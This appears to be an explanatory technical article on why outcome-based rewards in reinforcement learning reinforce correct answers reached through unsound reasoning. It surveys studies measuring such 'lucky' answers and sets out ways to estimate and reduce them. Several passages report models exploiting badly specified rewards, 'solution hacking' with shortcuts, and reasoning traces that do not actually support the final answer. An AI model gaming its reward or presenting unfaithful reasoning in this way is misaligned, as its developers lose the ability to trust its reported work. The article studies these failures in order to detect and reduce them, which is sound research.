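# Ranking sound teacher reasoning above lucky student answers in reward models

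## Reward models, teachers and students: the background

Language models that solve problems usually write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a short final answer that a program can compare with a reference answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, bad working that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a valid derivation. To address this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, train a second model, the reward model, to score a stronger model's correct answers above a weaker model's correct answers, because they expect the stronger model to reason better.

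### One answer, two solutions

A bag holds 64 marbles, and 16 of them are red. What is the probability of drawing a red one?

The first solution writes the probability as 16/64, divides top and bottom by 16, and gets 1/4. The second also starts from 16/64 but crosses out the 6 in both numbers, which leaves 1/4.

Crossing out a digit shared by the numerator and denominator is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. On 26/64 it gives 2/4, but the correct value is 13/32. Apart from trivial cases such as 10/20, it works for only four fractions below 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator, including 16/64. The error is easy to miss. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who simplified 16/64 this way in front of a probability class for engineers and heard no objection from the students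 for more than a minute and a half.

Reasoning is sound when the steps of the trace are valid and together justify the final answer. The reasoning can be sound or unsound and the answer correct or wrong, which gives four cases. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) has a name for each.

| | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Near ideal: divides by 16, writes 1/4 | Near-miss: divides by 16, then miscopies the result as 1/5 |
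| **Unsound reasoning** | Lucky guess: crosses out the 6s, writes 1/4 | Fully bad: divides 16 by the 48 other marbles, writes 1/3 |

The near-miss cell needs a looser reading of "sound" than the other three. If every step were valid, the result could not be wrong, so a near-miss is a trace that is valid until a late error. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* accordingly grades the validity of the process on a scale from 0 to 1.

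An outcome reward is blind to the rows of this table. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for a question $x$ and a response $y$ as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\},$$

which is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers of mathematical and engineering answers, contains a second example of what gets through. Asked for the area of a circle with radius 2, a model used the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$, and got $4\pi$. The area, $\pi r^2$, is also $4\pi$ at that one radius. A checker that looked only at the result accepted the response. Another rejected it, but only because it could not match "4pi" to "$4\pi$".

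The alternative is a process reward, which depends on the quality of the reasoning steps, for instance by adding up a score for each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measured errors in final answers separately from errors in reasoning traces. It concluded that outcome feedback is more economical when only the answers have to be right, but that getting low trace error requires process feedback or an approximation of it. Process rewards cost more to collect, and a model can exploit a badly specified one. They can also end up mostly rewarding correct answers. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* tested two process reward models and a plain outcome reward, and all three tracked the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the process, so lucky guesses earned about as much as good solutions.

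### Harmless slips and lucky answers

A flawed correct answer is a response that has the correct final answer but contains at least one invalid step. Other terms in the literature are "flawed positive" and "false positive". Many flawed correct answers are harmless, such as when a model tries an approach, makes a mistake, notices it and starts again. Lucky answers are the flawed correct answers whose reasoning does not support the result.

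*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted 24 correct answers with errors in their reasoning according to how each error affected the argument. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven had errors in side claims, and another seven had calculation errors that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the question was whether a parameter of a violin model rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The trace's argument for the direction was invalid, but its answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers that parameter.

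Two out of 24 is far too few to estimate a rate from, but the sorting shows that a response can contain an error without being lucky, so counting responses with errors can greatly overstate how many are lucky. Where the line falls depends partly on the grading rules, since exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement between graders in the paper's pilot. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) put the same distinction into a rubric by asking whether a flaw is load-bearing, meaning that the answer depends on it. Two language models independently applied the rubric to 239 correct responses and agreed on 228. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a mathematician, but it suggests that the distinction is workable.

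### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one response that the model samples during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of methods in use to one shape of update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $x$. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the response did than expected. The update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

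A popular way to compute the advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced. The model answers the same question $G$ times, the rollouts get rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In practice, the denominator also contains a small constant to prevent division by zero when all rewards in a group are equal (*OR Else*, 2026). With a single reward per response, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so the step that crosses out the 6s gets as much reinforcement as the step that correctly set up 16/64.

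In an invented example, the model answers the marble question four times. The outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A graded reward gives 1 for a sound solution, 0.4 for a lucky one and 0 for a wrong one.

| Group of four rollouts | Reward | Sound | Lucky | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 1 lucky, 2 wrong | Outcome | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 sound, 1 lucky, 2 wrong | Graded | +1.59 | +0.12 | −0.86 |
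| 3 sound, 1 lucky | Outcome | 0 | 0 | none |
| 3 sound, 1 lucky | Graded | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |

Under the outcome reward, the lucky rollout is reinforced as strongly as a sound one, or produces no learning signal once all four answers are correct. The graded reward does better, but the lucky rollout still has a slightly positive advantage as long as half of the group is wrong. Scoring lucky answers below sound ones is therefore not enough to discourage them. Their score must also fall below the group's average, which depends on the model's other answers.

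Dividing by the standard deviation gives a single correct rollout out of eight an advantage of about +2.65 under the outcome reward, even if it was correct by luck. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. Dropping it also weakens the signal from hard questions with a single success.

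Zhang and colleagues used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with an additional learned model instead of a group average. The sign of the advantage has the same effect in both methods.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model scores responses. In the standard design Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small extra layer on top. It reads a question and a response, then outputs a single number instead of text.

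Absolute scores are hard to collect consistently, so the usual training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to the same question, one of which carries the label "better". The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $p_i$ turns this into

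$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_j-r_i}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \text{with } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training should make the observed preferences probable, so the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 if both responses get the same score, 0.13 if the better one leads by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

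The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference. The model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature of the text that tends to separate better responses from worse ones, whether or not the designers cared about that feature. The choice of pairs also limits what the model can learn. If every pair contains one correct answer and one wrong answer, the model is never trained to tell two correct answers apart, and training doesn't directly reward it for scoring the division by 16 above the crossed-out 6s.

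### Teachers and students

Distillation trains a small model, the student, with the help of a stronger one, the teacher. In its simplest form, called supervised fine-tuning, the teacher answers a large set of questions and the student learns to predict each next word of those answers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the teacher works out what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes by converting 50 minutes to 5/6 of an hour and multiplying by 12 to get $10. The student learns to reproduce these steps as well as the answer.

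For each question, the method uses the answer that most teacher samples agree on as a pseudo-label, so it needs no human answer key. The student trains only on teacher responses that match this label. Because the filter checks final answers, a teacher response that reached the matching answer by luck would also pass.

Fine-tuning trains the student on good responses but doesn't evaluate the student's own. Zhang and colleagues wanted the reward model to fill that gap. They rank correct teacher answers above correct student answers, and correct student answers above wrong student answers. The first comparison is unusual because both responses have the same final answer. They justify it by observing that a student may follow an incorrect path to the right answer, while the teacher's reasoning is typically more concise and reliable. The comparison relies heavily on this tendency, because the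 label records only who wrote each response and nobody has checked the reasoning in either.

### Valid, used, or well written

"Good reasoning" can mean at least three things, and a training method can improve one of them without touching the others.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid if each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. In mathematics, one can often test this mechanically by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

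Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it actually produced the answer. They suggest testing this by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also requires a faithful trace to disclose everything critical to the conclusion, but not to mirror the internal computation piece by piece. Faithfulness and validity are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. A model that saw the marble problem many times in training may have the answer 1/4 before it writes anything, so the division by 16 that follows is valid but has no effect on the answer. Another model may actually get its answer by crossing out digits, as written in its trace, which is then faithful but invalid.

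In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's answer causally depends on its reasoning trace. They cut the trace off at successive points, force the model to answer at once, and measure how far the probability of its eventual answer differs from the probability after the full trace. If the cuts make no difference, the answer did not depend on the trace. Their second metric is whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace, both with and without seeing the question. This tests whether the trace is explicit enough to follow, but not whether it is valid. An invalid trace such as "16/64, cross out the 6s" would probably pass.

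Finally, a trace can read well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this plausibility, meaning that the reasoning appears coherent and logical whether or not it is valid. How well a step reads is a poor guide to whether it affects the model's answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two self-checking remarks that read almost alike in one solution to a geometry problem. They restarted the model many times from each point and found that one remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching the correct final answer, while the other, which exposed a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged such steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Training a model for the task helped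 a good deal on responses with wrong answers and much less on those with correct ones.

A reward model is in the same position as those judges, since it has only the text. That text mostly doesn't show whether the trace produced the answer. It does show whether the reasoning is valid, but checking this requires following the argument, and polish is much easier to detect. The question is whether a ranking of responses can train a reward model to reward valid reasoning, when the ranking records only which response is better. Higher accuracy in the trained student would not answer this question, because accuracy would also rise if the student reached correct answers more often through invalid reasoning.

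## How often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning

Rewarding sound reasoning takes more work than checking final answers, so a developer should first find out how many correct answers come from luck. For multiple-choice questions, the chance of guessing correctly gives a rough estimate. For questions with open answers, that chance is close to zero, yet people who read the traces find many correct answers with flawed reasoning.

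### What guessing predicts

Let $s$ be the chance that the model reasons soundly about a question, and assume that sound reasoning always gives the correct answer. Let $g$ be the chance that unsound reasoning hits the correct answer anyway. An attempt is then correct and sound with probability $s$, and correct but lucky with probability $(1-s)g$. The share of lucky answers among the correct ones is

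$$L=\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

A model that reasons soundly half the time and otherwise guesses blindly among four options has $s=0.5$ and $g=0.25$. Out of 1,000 attempts, it reasons soundly in 500 and guesses correctly in 125 of the rest, so 125 of its 625 correct answers, or 20%, are lucky. With ten options, the lucky share falls to 50 out of 550, or 9%. A weaker model with $s=0.2$ and four options gets 200 correct answers by sound reasoning and 200 by luck, a lucky share of 50%.

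Nobody can observe $s$ without reading traces, but accuracy is easy to measure. Writing $a$ for accuracy and substituting $a=s+(1-s)g$ gives

$$L=\frac{g\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-g)}.$$

On four-option questions, blind guessing therefore implies a lucky share of 50% at 40% accuracy and only 4% at 90% accuracy.

The share of correct answers that are lucky can be much higher on a single hard question than on average. With $s=0.02$ and four options, it is 92%. GRPO also gives a rare correct rollout its largest advantage on these hard questions.

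### Easy wrong options make luck more common

Models rarely guess blindly. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split $g$ into a random part and a systematic part. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that checks final answers.) With $n$ options,

$$g=\frac{\lambda}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,q,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing and $q$ is the chance that a model with flawed reasoning still prefers the correct option to the wrong ones, known as distractors. If the distractors are obviously silly, $q$ is high, because the model can eliminate them without understanding the question. If they match mistakes that the model tends to make, $q$ is low. As an invented example, take four options, $\lambda=0.5$ and $s=0.5$. With weak distractors and $q=0.6$, the lucky share is 30%. With strong ones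 and $q=0.1$, it is 15%. Blind guessing would give 20%.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave correct answers with flawed reasoning. A language model judged each response, and people then verified the judgments. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, such answers made up 24.1% of responses when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. If the models had guessed blindly, and unsound reasoning were equally common in both formats, the rate would have fallen fivefold, but it fell about 2.5-fold. On medical exam questions, stronger distractors cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0% with the number of options unchanged. Under blind guessing, the rate would not have changed. The paper reports these rates as shares of all responses, so the shares among correct answers are higher.

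To strengthen the distractors, a generator model writes new wrong options, and the method keeps those that the trained model picks more often than the ones they replace. For 222 of 5,000 questions, however, the generator proposed at least one option equivalent to the correct answer, such as "Vitamin B1" for "Thiamine", and a separate check had to remove it.

Distractor quality affected training too. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and tested it on ten-option ones. Its accuracy was 39.87% when the training questions kept only their weakest distractor and 46.98% when they kept only the strongest. They did not test whether the more accurate model also reasoned more soundly.

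In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions alone. They saw it reach correct answers through completely illogical reasoning, but did not measure how often this happened.

### Why luck survives without options

Converting the questions to an open format seems like an easy way to reduce lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest often used to test models, are integers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand attempts. Even with $s=0.2$, the formula predicts a lucky share of only 0.4%.

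In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), human annotators read 71 correct answers to AIME problems and found flaws in 29 of them (41%). The answers came from two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One version was trained with an outcome reward and the other with a reward that grades the reasoning.

Suppose a model gets 20% of such problems right, and 41% of those correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. Unsound reasoning then reaches the right answer about 9% of the time, which is about 90 times the rate of blind guessing. Not all of those correct answers are lucky, but if only a quarter were, the rate would still be about 25 times that of guessing.

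Mang and colleagues sorted the errors of the outcome-trained model into six types.

| Error type | Typical case | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
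| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x=-5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these error types matter more than others. One more line would often fix a missing check that $x\neq 0$, and some errors under "outcome irrelevance" are harmless slips in side remarks, but a miracle step leaves the answer with no support.

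Several of these types depend on how the problems are built. Contest problems often reduce a result to one integer, for instance by asking for $m+n$ where a probability equals $m/n$. In one example from the paper, the correct probability is 7/22 and faulty reasoning gives 9/20, but both sums are 29. In another, a point goes through the same sequence of two reflections and a shift six times, and the task is to recover the starting point from the final one. The model undid the sequence only twice. Its answer was still correct because applying the sequence twice returns any point to its original position, a fact missing from the model's reasoning.

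Miracle steps need a different explanation, one that accounts for where the correct result comes from. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected 64 high-probability candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set, whereas 64 different integers drawn at random would include the answer to an AIME problem 6.4% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, against 63% of problems with other types of error. So the correct answer is often among the model's likely outputs before it reasons, and when a derivation fails, the model can switch to an answer to which it already assigned high probability.

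Mang and colleagues consider memorized answers from pretraining a likely contributor, but they call the link correlational. The model could also be guessing from a rough sense of what kind of number fits. For a problem with the answer 540, it also proposed 480, 600, 900 and 1080. Using problems written after the model's training data was collected would rule out memorized answers but not such guesses.

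Larger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of 2025 and had people check the reasoning behind the correct answers. It was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates don't measure how often the models reason badly in general, because the questions were chosen for inviting flawed solutions. The o4-mini figure is also hard to interpret because its traces were so terse that annotators sometimes could not tell whether a step was wrong or just unwritten.

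### The share rises with difficulty

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest expert-labeled collection. It contains 3,400 solutions, half with correct final answers, from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. People with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the earliest error in each solution. The table compares their results with the human labels from Mang and colleagues.

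| Problem set | Level | Flawed share of correct answers, Zheng and colleagues | Flawed share of correct answers, Mang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% | |
| MATH | High-school competition | 18.8% | 14% |
| AIME | Advanced competition | | 41% |
| AMC | Competition | | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% | 53% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% | |

The gap on OlympiadBench has no single explanation, because both the models and the annotators' rules differ. But the share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning clearly rises with problem difficulty, and Zheng and colleagues found this for every model they tested. The formula also predicts this rise, because harder problems lower $s$ and leave more room for luck. *FAPO* (2025), which proposes a training method, puts the share at 20–40% of correct rollouts across various models before reinforcement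 learning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, so their definition of a false positive is closer to that of a lucky answer. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning again rose with problem difficulty. Model size alone did not prevent flawed reasoning. On AIME problems, a math-specialized model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. They did not test models that produce long reasoning traces, which are now standard.

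Wang and colleagues also found that flawed answers persisted however many samples they drew, and that these answers inflated pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ attempts is correct. If a model can never solve a problem soundly but reaches the correct answer 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of passing with 100 attempts and a 92% chance with 256. A high pass@N on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has sound solutions for training to reinforce. For example, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the outcome-trained model of Mang and colleagues found the correct answer to about 58% of AIME 2024 problems, but a judge model accepted the reasoning of at least one correct attempt for only 26.7%.

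All of these figures depend on someone's judgment of what counts as an error. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using synthetic word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on valid traces only. On problems of the length seen in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the longest test problems, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic and formatting but used the wrong quantities, such as one variable in place of another with the same value.

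Guessing explains only part of this. Answers in these problems are integers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With $g=0.15$ and $a=0.58$, the formula gives a lucky share of 13%, less than half of what the program found. The models are tiny by current standards, so the rate does not carry over to larger ones. But the experiment shows that training on flawless traces does not guarantee valid reasoning on harder problems.

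The broadest audit of recent large models is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). A panel of judge models flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers as "solution hacking", depending on the model, with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi-K3. In a separate comparison by difficulty, the rate rose from 2.2% on common mathematical problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

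Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack is broader than unsound reasoning. It covers any solution that replaces the step a problem is meant to test with a search, a guess or a recalled formula. In their main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby primes and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model skipped the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so checking the product proves the answer is correct. Someone who wants to reward sound reasoning should therefore accept this solution, even though it might not be acceptable in a test of number theory.

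One of their experiments roughly shows how much these shortcuts contribute to scores. They told a model solving hard math problems to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of all problems with an answer that was both correct and accepted by the judge fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from correct answers that the judge had rejected.

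### Measuring the share in a training run

Published rates of unsound reasoning among correct answers vary too much with the model, problem difficulty and the definition of "unsound" to replace measuring the rate for a particular model. The basic procedure is to sample correct answers from the model, have experts or a judge model mark the reasoning, and adjust the resulting rate for the marker's errors.

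The sample should come from the questions planned for training, since the share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning can be very different on a benchmark of different difficulty. It also helps to look separately at the harder questions, which the model sometimes gets wrong, because under GRPO an outcome reward reinforces lucky answers only on those questions.

The marking scheme should separate luck from harmless slips, as the rubric in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* does. That rubric also has a "not sure" grade, which is useful because even experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the verdict, and they discarded about 30%. If the contested solutions are flawed more or less often than the rest, discarding them biases the estimated share of flawed solutions, so it is better to report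 how much that share would change if all or none of them were flawed.

Experts are slow and expensive, so most large audits rely on a judge model. Suppose the judge catches a fraction $c$ of flawed traces and clears a fraction $k$ of sound ones. If the true flawed share is $p$, the judge flags

$$f=p\,c+(1-p)(1-k),$$

and solving for $p$ gives the correction

$$p=\frac{f-(1-k)}{c+k-1}.$$

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsound reasoning ($c=0.8$) and passes 90% of sound reasoning ($k=0.9$). If 30% of correct answers rest on unsound reasoning, the judge flags 31% of them, of which 24 points are real flaws and 7 are false alarms. The two figures are close only because the false alarms nearly offset the 6 points of flaws the judge misses. The overestimate grows as the true share falls. The same judge flags 24% when the true share is 20%, and 10% when no answers are flawed.

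The labels from Mang and colleagues show how much a judge's errors can inflate the estimate. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people had found flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones. It therefore flagged 45% of correct answers, while people found flaws in 35%. The paper describes these false alarms as very few, but they affected one sound solution in six. On the easier MATH problems, the judge flagged 30% and people found flaws in only 14%. Using the formula to correct for the judge's overall error rates lowers the 30% to 16%.

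The corrected estimate depends on the assumed error rates. Suppose the judge has flagged 31% and the assumed rates are $c=0.8$ and $k=0.9$, which gives an estimate of 30%. If the judge clears only 85% of sound traces, rather than 90%, the correct estimate is 25%. If it catches only 70% of flawed traces, rather than 80%, the correct estimate is 35%. Even if the error rates are known exactly, a sample of 200 marked answers gives a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way.

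Planted errors and benchmark results can both provide these rates without labeling everything by hand. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) plants an invalid step in a worked solution and then restores the correct final answer, so the flaw's location is known in advance. Running the judge on these altered solutions measures $c$, and running it on the originals measures $k$. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports that on the ProcessBench benchmark, its verifier wrongly accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of sound ones. But ProcessBench also contains solutions with wrong final answers, whose errors may be easier to find than errors in solutions with correct answers.

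Error rates measured on one set of solutions can be badly wrong for another, as the audit by Ren and colleagues shows. They compared their judge panel with experts on 300 solutions. The experts marked 35.2% as hacks, while the panel flagged 32.4% but caught only 61% of the hacks the experts found. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their reported rates are lower bounds. But these figures also imply that the panel flagged about 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. At that rate, it would flag more solutions from a model that never hacks than the 11.0% it flagged among Kimi-K3's correct answers. The panel's error rates must therefore have been different in the main audit, perhaps because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the experts' set. The lower rates in the main audit could be too low or too high.

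A safer design is to have experts check random samples of both the answers the judge flagged and those it cleared. Suppose the judge flags 310 of 1,000 correct answers and clears the other 690. Experts then read 100 from each group and find flawed reasoning in 77 of the flagged answers and 9 of the cleared ones. The estimated share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is $0.31\times 0.77+0.69\times 0.09$, or 30%, and calculating it requires no error rates from other sources. If the experts also note which flaws the answer depends on, the same 200 readings can be used to estimate the lucky share.

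## What training on final answers alone does to reasoning

Suppose a model answers one question eight times. Two responses are sound and correct, two are lucky and four are wrong. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, GRPO gives the two lucky responses the same advantage of +1 as the two sound ones.

Training on final answers alone can make unsound reasoning more or less common, depending on how often that reasoning reaches the right answer. The update reinforces unsound reasoning that gets the answer right, but it also makes wrong answers less likely, and unsound reasoning usually produces most of those.

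### Why unsound reasoning can lose on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem about GRPO. Let $s$ again be the share of responses with sound reasoning and $g$ the chance that unsound reasoning hits the correct answer. Sound reasoning now gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, which can be below 1 because of late slips. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is $\mu=s\alpha+(1-s)g$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The average advantages are

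$$\bar A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-g)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}}=-\frac{s(\alpha-g)}{\sigma}.$$

When $\alpha > g$, sound reasoning has a positive average and unsound reasoning a negative one. With $\alpha=0.9$, $g=0.25$ and $s=0.3$, the mean reward is 0.445 and the standard deviation is 0.497.

| Response | Share of all responses | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct | 27% | +1.12 |
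| Sound, wrong | 3% | −0.90 |
| Unsound, correct | 17.5% | +1.12 |
| Unsound, wrong | 52.5% | −0.90 |

Sound reasoning averages +0.92 and unsound reasoning −0.39, yet each lucky rollout still gets +1.12.

The theorem assumes, first, that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning on the question at hand and, second, that the group is large enough for stable estimates and contains both correct and wrong answers. The second assumption matters less than it seems, because small groups make individual updates noisier but don't change the signs of the averages.

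A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns sound reasoning's share of all responses, not of correct ones. Suppose training multiplied the probability of every correct response in the table by the same factor until no wrong answers were left. Sound reasoning would rise from 30% to 61% of responses, but lucky answers would still make up 39% of correct responses, as they did before training.

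The share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning will fall only if training on other questions helps. When simplifying fractions, crossing out the 6s gives the right result for 16/64 and the wrong one for 26/64, so an outcome reward reinforces the habit on the first question and discourages it on the second. Dividing by a common factor works on both. Developers who use outcome rewards hope that the model learns methods that carry over between questions, and that sound methods succeed on more of them.

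### When a shortcut works too well

On the marble question alone, the theorem's first assumption fails, because both methods always give 1/4. Even when the assumption holds on average, training can favor one unsound method over sound reasoning. In the example above, unsound reasoning made up 70% of responses and succeeded a quarter of the time. Suppose 15% of all responses use an unsound shortcut that always works on this question, and the other 55% that are unsound almost never succeed. The average success rate for unsound reasoning is still 25%, but the shortcut has an average advantage of +1.12, compared with +0.92 for sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pretraining can produce correct answers in this way, and that training may then reinforce those biases.

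Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, describe when to expect this. Write $R$ for the reward, $C$ for the features of a question that sound reasoning uses, and $S$ for the features that a shortcut uses. Their first condition is

$$R\perp C\mid S,$$

which means that on the training questions, $C$ adds nothing to the prediction of the reward once $S$ is known. Their second condition is that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training then tends towards the shortcut, and more questions of the same kind don't help. If the shortcut works on a share $\eta$ of question types and costs at least $\delta$ on the rest, the expected loss on a broader test is at least $(1-\eta)\delta$, however many training examples there are.

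Chen and colleagues changed a rule of arithmetic in the prompt, for instance by putting addition before multiplication, and tested models on 472 competition problems rewritten this way. An outcome-supervised version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.2% on the original problems to 43.6% on the altered ones, while a process-supervised version fell from 81.1% to 73.4%. The two versions differed by less than 2 points on the original problems, so testing on those alone would have missed almost all of the gap. However, the "shortcut" here is the normal order of operations, which is correct outside the experiment, and a model that can't follow a changed rule doesn't necessarily reason unsoundly on ordinary problems. The paper also gives few details of how the two versions were trained, so the type of supervision may not explain the whole gap.

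### Soundness before and after training

To test their theorem, Wen and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't count lucky answers as successes. They call it CoT-Pass@K. It is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has both a correct answer and a correct trace. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Suppose 6 of 16 responses have the correct answer and only 2 of those have a correct trace. With four attempts, the pass rate is 88% if only the answer must be correct, and 45% if the trace must be correct too.

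Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers using DAPO, a public recipe based on GRPO. On the ordinary measure, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Other researchers had taken this as evidence that such training only makes existing solutions more frequent. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training cutoff.

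The stricter measure removes lucky answers such as one the base model gave to an AIME problem. The task was to find a lower limit on the squared diagonal of any rhombus placed in a certain way on a hyperbola. The model's solution treated the rhombus as a square, for which the squared diagonal is 960. It then confused a coordinate with a distance, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

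The advantage was less clear on the easier MATH-500 and AMC problems, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics questions and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on mathematics problems with integer answers.

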